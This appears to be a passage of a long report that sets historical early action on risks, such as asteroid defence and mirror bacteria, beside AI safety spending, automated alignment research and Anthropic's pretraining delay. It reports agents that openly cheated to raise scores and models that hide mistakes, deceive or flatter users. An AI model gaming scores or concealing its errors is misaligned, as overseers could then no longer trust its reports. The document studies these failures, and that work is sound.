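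The moratorium delayed a few lines of research by about seven months. That was reasonable while no one knew whether the research was dangerous, and the scientists loosened the rules once they knew more. But the moratorium is a weak example of averting a catastrophe, because there was probably no catastrophe to avert. It also shows how narrow an agreement among scientists can be. The organisers at Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda, and in the same years the Soviet Union was starting a secret programme that used the new methods to make pathogens more dangerous.

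### Asteroids

Few scientists thought much about asteroid impacts until 1980, when the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues argued that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. Even after that, astronomers who proposed a defence against asteroids complained of the "giggle factor", meaning that officials found it hard to discuss the subject with a straight face. It didn't help that the astronomers called their search Spaceguard, a name they took from Arthur C. Clarke's science fiction novel *Rendezvous with Rama*. Officials became much more interested after July 1994, when fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark marks as wide as the Earth.

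In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, which are large enough to threaten civilisation. It reached that goal around 2010, and none of the ones it has found has a significant chance of hitting the Earth in the next hundred years. A 2005 law also required NASA to find 90 per cent of those more than 140 metres across by 2020, but by 2025 it had found fewer than half.

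The search for asteroids has given people less reason to worry about an impact, though it hasn't changed any asteroid's path. If astronomers have found 95 per cent of the large asteroids and found that none of these will hit the Earth in the next century, the chance of a large impact in that time is only about a twentieth of what it seemed before. Early in 2025, the estimated chance that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 rose to about 3 per cent, then fell to almost zero within weeks as measurements improved. This was hardly a false alarm, since something with a 3 per cent chance of happening usually doesn't happen.

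People would also need to be able to deflect an asteroid that they found heading for Earth. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that circles a larger one. The mission cost about $325 million. NASA's minimum for success was a 73-second change in the time Dimorphos takes to complete an orbit, and the impact shortened that time by 33 minutes. DART changed the asteroid's speed by less than 3 millimetres per second. By simple multiplication, that would move it some 850 kilometres off course in ten years, compared with the Earth's radius of about 6,400 kilometres. Deflecting an asteroid away from Earth this way would therefore take decades of warning, a heavier spacecraft, or several spacecraft.

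American spending on planetary defence grew from a few million dollars a year in 2007 to around $300 million by the mid-2020s, much of it for a new space telescope. The programme is probably the most orderly ever run against an extinction risk, but it also had the easiest task. Astronomers can calculate the orbits of asteroids decades ahead. No company profits from increasing the risk, and no country gives its rivals an advantage by refraining from doing so. A single government can pay for the whole defence. The closest thing to a strategic problem is that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it, as the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994.

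### Mirror bacteria

Every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA with a right-handed sugar. Chemists can make mirror images of many of these molecules, and some biologists hoped eventually to assemble a whole bacterium from them. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating such a bacterium.

Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, and a mirror molecule has the wrong shape, as a left-hand glove does for a right hand. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many predators could not digest it, so it might grow unchecked in people, animals and plants. It could feed on some nutrients that are the same in both forms, and engineers could give it the ability to use others. The scientists published a technical report of about 300 pages with the warning,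 and judged that mirror bacteria were at least ten years away.

The warning was hard to dismiss as a fantasy of outsiders, because the signatories included Nobel laureates and several people who had worked towards mirror cells themselves. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had already dropped her project. During 2025 scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss what to restrict, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells. People disagreed more about whether to restrict the steps that come before a cell. Mirror molecules could make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and chemists who work on them did not want to lose that possibility. Some people want research to stop before anyone makes a mirror ribosome, the machinery that a cell uses to make proteins, because having one would make the remaining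 steps much easier.

This restraint required little sacrifice, because nobody had a product, a factory or many years of work to give up. Collingridge thought early control was possible for that reason, and here scientists knew enough to use it. It will be hard to establish whether they prevented anything. Researchers can test whether parts of the immune system respond to isolated mirror molecules, and the results could make the danger look larger or smaller. But nobody can release the organism to see what it does. If no one ever builds one, the warning may look like either Montreal or Asilomar in fifty years' time.

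### Six features of a hard case

AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) lists six features that might make a danger especially hard to prevent. The predicted event is unlike earlier problems, respected scientists are not very worried, and the prediction is complicated. The remedy is of little use for anything else. People get one attempt, with little feedback about whether it is working. And they begin at least fifteen years before they expect the event. AI Impacts examined Szilárd's efforts and Wells's novel. The table applies the same definitions to the other cases as well:

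| Case | Novel | Scientists unworried | Complex prediction | Narrow remedy | Little feedback | 15 years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilárd's patent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Probably |
| Year 2000 | Partly | No | No | Mostly | No | No |
| Ozone | Yes | At first | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Asteroids | Partly | At first | No | Mostly | No | Yes |
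| Mirror bacteria | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Possibly |

Only Szilárd's patent comes close to having all six. The bomb arrived eleven years after he filed the patent, but he may well have expected it to take longer. AI Impacts calls the patent a reasonably good example and rates Wells's novel lower, because people write novels for many reasons and it is unclear whether Wells meant his as a remedy.

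AI Impacts wanted to know whether such successes are rare because people seldom try or because they usually fail. One patent isn't enough evidence to tell, especially one that described the wrong reaction. The table suggests that feedback matters a lot. Engineers could set clocks forward, chemists could measure chlorine and tighten the treaty, the NIH could feed altered bacteria to mice, and NASA could practise on an asteroid that threatened nobody. In each case people discovered that they had misjudged something while they still had time to correct it. But six well-known cases are a small and unrepresentative sample, and forgotten failures are missing from it.

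The list also leaves out why Szilárd's secrecy campaign failed. One laboratory could ruin the plan and had reasons to. The few companies that made most of the world's CFCs could sell substitutes, and a treaty bound their competitors as well. Biologists in 1974 put off experiments for seven months, and mirror-cell researchers gave up a distant goal. In 1939 Joliot-Curie's team would have had to give up a great discovery while believing others were about to publish it.

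AI Impacts made its comparison because some people thought that efforts to make AI safe had all six features. That was easier to argue in 2016 than it is now, because many AI researchers have since said they take the danger seriously, and developers can study real failures such as those at PyPI and Hugging Face. But none of the successful cases involved companies racing to build the dangerous thing.

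## What spending on AI safety has achieved

The companies racing to build more powerful AI systems also pay for much of the research into making those systems safe. Charities and governments pay for most of the rest. Nobody publishes a complete account of this spending, and the available figures measure different things.

The field's largest charitable funder is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Among governments, Britain is one of the biggest spenders. Its AI Security Institute tests new models and funds outside researchers, partly through a grant programme called the Alignment Project. The table sets their budgets beside what companies spend on AI in general:

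| Spender | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $40 million over five months of 2025 | Planned grants for technical safety research |
| AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year | The whole institute, including its tests of models |
| Alignment Project | £15 million in 2025, £27 million by February 2026 | Grants for alignment research, partly paid for by companies |
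| OpenAI | $6.7 billion in the first half of 2025 | All research and development, including some safety research |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | About $400 billion in 2025, and about $650 billion planned for 2026 | Buildings and equipment, mostly data centres and chips, which also serve customers |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some amounts twice, but no reasonable correction would close the gap. OpenAI's research and development cost about $37 million a day, nearly as much as Open Philanthropy planned to give away in five months.

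Few people work on AI safety. Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and another 500 on related subjects such as policy, up from a total of about 400 in 2022. McAleese counted staff at organisations he could identify, so he probably missed some people who study the same problems without calling their work AI safety.

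### Pledges and targets

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend 20 per cent of "the compute we've secured to date" on a new team over the next four years. The team was supposed to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The promise did not cover computing power OpenAI bought later, so if the company used ten times the July 2023 amount over the four years, the team's share would be 2 per cent.

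OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI broke up the team and said that other research groups would continue its work. *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the company had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never given it anything close to the promised 20 per cent of its computing power. The promise had no yearly schedule and no auditor, so outsiders learned that OpenAI had not kept it only because people left and spoke about it.

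In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), published the same month, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 24 colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A third of OpenAI's research and development spending for the first half of 2025 would have been about $2.2 billion, or 55 times Open Philanthropy's programme. Bengio and colleagues based the one-third figure on a judgement that safety deserves effort on a similar scale to capability, rather than on a calculation like Jones's. They estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of publications on AI concerned safety.

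Outsiders can't check whether any company meets that target. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing power and that independent auditors verify the reports. Larsen and Dean (2026), Lifland's colleagues at the AI Futures Project, show what a report might look like in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Their hypothetical company uses 64 per cent of its computing power for capability research, 19 per cent for customers, 4 per cent for filters against misuse and 4 per cent for other research, including safety.

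### What researchers have measured

In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic reported that AI agents could do one kind of safety research largely by themselves. The researchers chose ten ways in which small, openly available models misbehave, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and used a standard test to score each one. For each problem, the agents proposed a fix, tested it, looked at the score and tried again. They had to improve the score without making the model less capable, and they succeeded with all ten.

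An agent that can see its score may learn to do well only on that one test. Chen and colleagues therefore tried the best methods on benchmarks the agents had not seen, and in long simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The methods still worked, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as those the agents had practised on.

Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the safety gap and the human researchers closed 20 per cent. If a model had been honest in 60 per cent of cases and the goal was 100 per cent, the agents' methods would raise its honesty to 94 per cent and the researchers' methods to 68 per cent. Starting from human ideas did not help the agents.

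Eight hours is a short time for a research project, and the agents' advantage came from testing one method after another. The comparison is good evidence that trial and error works when a computer can score every attempt, but weaker evidence about who would do better over six months on a problem that nobody has defined.

Much of safety research is deciding which problems and methods are worth the effort. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could make such decisions. Experienced researchers read proposals for safety experiments, scored them, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. *TASTE* kept only the judgements in which the researchers were strongly confident, which left 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, a model had to pick the proposal the researchers preferred.

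The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of the pairs. A coin toss would agree on 50 per cent, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree on 77 per cent. With only 92 pairs, a coin would do as well as Fable 5 about one time in 25, so the model may have had little skill at the task. Newer models are not obviously better. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

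One reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers and Fable 5 had too little time. By the reader's calculation, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 wrote little before answering and could not search the web. The objection is reasonable, and a longer test might give different results. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts, who may prefer the wrong proposal. Checking their judgments would require carrying out both proposals in each pair and comparing the results.

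### Whether better scores mean less danger

Correcting a measured failure lowers the chance of catastrophe if the same fault in training could cause both. Suppose a model hides its mistakes from users because its training rewarded it for looking successful. A more powerful model with the same fault might hide something much worse. A method that makes the first model honest could also prevent the second from causing a disaster. The agents' results on unseen tests suggest that some methods carry over to new cases. Corrections that need little human work would also let researchers spend more time on problems that have no benchmark.

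But the largest models in the study were only 4.7 times the size of the small ones, and leading companies' models are far larger. A benchmark also measures only the failures its designers thought of, and Anthropic's own tests had underestimated the problem with Mythos 5.

Agents can also raise a score while missing the purpose of the work. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact, a research organisation. When told to raise a score, the agents sometimes cheated openly, and nobody could easily predict when they would. At other times they misunderstood what the score was meant to represent. Each project produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes, full of jargon, and researchers who read them often got the wrong impression. A company that relied on such agents might therefore save less staff time than it expected.

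*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when a company combines many results to decide whether its next model is safe, its estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. The agents share training data and methods, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and the people who check them share biases too.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much it could matter whether safety studies share an assumption. Suppose a company thinks its new model has a 50 per cent chance of being safe. Five studies then give reassuring results, each three times as likely if the model is safe as if it isn't. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 50 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. If all five rest on the same untested assumption, they may be worth no more than one study, in which case the chance falls only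 to 25 per cent. As *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* points out, every study could be correct and the company's conclusion could still be wrong.

Human researchers share assumptions too, so shared assumptions are a reason to check how the results depend on one another, not to reject automated research. Still, a thousand cheap studies may be worth much less than a thousand times as much as one. Gan's model depends on how fast safety research lowers the hazard rate, which neither the agents' experiment nor *TASTE* measures.

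### Paying for time

A company can also improve safety by giving up some progress. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to make the model better aligned and to protect its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it.

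Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. That is more than a sixth of McAleese's estimate of the number of technical safety researchers worldwide in 2025, although he would not have counted all the security staff. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

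Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect Anthropic to make up nearly all of the lost time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) puts the median delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities at only 2 to 3 days, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher. This estimate may be compatible with a delay of several weeks to Anthropic's next model, because a dangerous model some generations later could still arrive almost on time.

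The estimate comes from a computer model of AI progress, not from observation. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes an earlier version, which predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the automation of all coding or superintelligence. It includes the effect of better AI speeding up AI research. To estimate the effect of a delay, the forecasters compare the predicted dates with and without it. They chose many of the model's settings by judgement, and different settings give different dates, so Lifland reports a median.

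A simplified calculation shows how a 42-day delay can set research back by only two or three days. While Anthropic waits, its researchers keep running experiments with the models they already have, so they lose only the extra help the new model would have given them. If that model would have made research 6 per cent faster, getting it 42 days late would set research back about two and a half days. The 6 per cent is invented, and the actual calculation has many more parts. The loss would be larger if researchers could learn some things only from the full training run.

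The AI Futures Project's estimates for other kinds of restraint are much larger:

| Restraint | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late, other research continues | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| Companies wait 14 days before using each new model for capability research | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, 4 weeks until nearly all office work is |
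| They wait 60 to 90 days | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |
| They use at most 15 per cent of their computing power for capability research from January 2027 | About a year until AI starts improving itself very rapidly |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The wait applies to every new AI model, so the delays add up. Gould and Bostock (2026) find in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Like Lifland, they used the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent evidence. They also point out that Amodei had spoken of gaining "an extra year or two", which none of his proposals would achieve in that model.

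The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher. In September he compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changes the lower speed to 85. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks may well be a lot for one company to give up but make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives.

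The estimate of 2 to 3 days also leaves out one benefit of Anthropic's delay. If the company uses December to fix a weakness that would have let someone steal the new model, it has lowered the risk even if every later milestone arrives on time. Nobody outside the company can yet estimate this benefit, because it depends on what the staff achieve.

### The speed of progress

Safety researchers also have less time for each advance in AI capability than they used to. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the independent AI evaluator METR used the company's internal data to estimate that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of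 the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors go faster.

In November, OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text after pretraining. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) says the record shows "remarkable acceleration". METR calculated from it that the models' errors had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Better prediction usually makes a model more capable, but this doesn't mean that AI is becoming dangerous seven times faster.

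Under Gan's assumptions, doubling the speed of AI progress could more than double the hazard rate that remains after the same amount of progress. If safety research halves the hazard rate every eight months, it cuts the rate by 79 per cent in 18 months. If AI makes 18 months' progress in nine, safety research cuts the rate by only 54 per cent in that time. It would have to become twice as productive to make up the difference.

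AI could speed up the easier half of safety research as much as it speeds up capability research. This half consists of correcting failures that have a benchmark, a well-specified task that Chen and colleagues' agents did well. People are still needed for the harder half, choosing which failures to worry about, because that task is not well specified and the models in *TASTE* did it poorly.

### Three explanations and how to test them

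One explanation for the modest results is that safety research has had too little money for anyone to judge it. OpenAI's team never received the computing power it expected, and no company is known to have spent a third of its research budget on safety. This explanation would gain support if a company greatly increased its safety spending and its models then caused fewer serious incidents in real use, while the models of a rival that had not done so showed no such improvement. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 people is a small, imperfect test, because the company is changing other things at the same time. If its next model is no safer than the trend would predict, a shortage of staff was probably not the main problem. The *TASTE* results also suggest a limit to what money can do quickly, because someone still has to decide which proposals deserve funding.

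A more cynical explanation is that the money mostly serves the companies. Customers dislike deceptive products, so a company would pay to correct deception even if it cared nothing about catastrophe. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned, and notes that he was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent December on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, somebody inside the company would reveal it.

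Audited reports on the use of computing power could help settle that argument. The cynical reading of the delay would look right if they showed that the chips reserved for pretraining had gone to other capability research, and wrong if they showed a large and lasting shift to safety work that no customer would pay for. Some evidence already counts against that reading. Rojas reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, which must have cost the company sales. But Anthropic had earlier chosen the more usable version of Mythos 5 over one that might have been safer.

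Amodei answers Karpf by arguing that a careful company changes how its competitors behave. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. His evidence comes from his own experience of hiring, and it would be much stronger if OpenAI or Google delayed a training run because Anthropic had delayed one.

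The remaining explanation is that safety research works but capability research is faster. Amodei (2026) took this view in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that investing in prevention was no longer enough unless companies also slowed down to give prevention "time to keep up". Of the three explanations, this one fits the published measurements best. Researchers have corrected the failures they could define, newer Claude models did less harm than Mythos 5 in a simulation of Mythos 5's worst break-in, and METR found that capability was improving faster than before.

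Researchers could test whether safety research is keeping up with AI by recording how long each correction lasts. If a method that makes today's models honest still works on models a hundred times larger, safety research is keeping up with that one problem, at least. If each new generation of models needs a new correction and brings failures that no benchmark covered, safety research is falling behind. Slowing capability research would be a more direct test. Larsen and Dean think a year gained this way would most likely not be enough to prevent a catastrophe, and Lifland thinks many years are necessary. If companies slowed down for a year and serious failures became no rarer, a lack of time would not have been the main problem.
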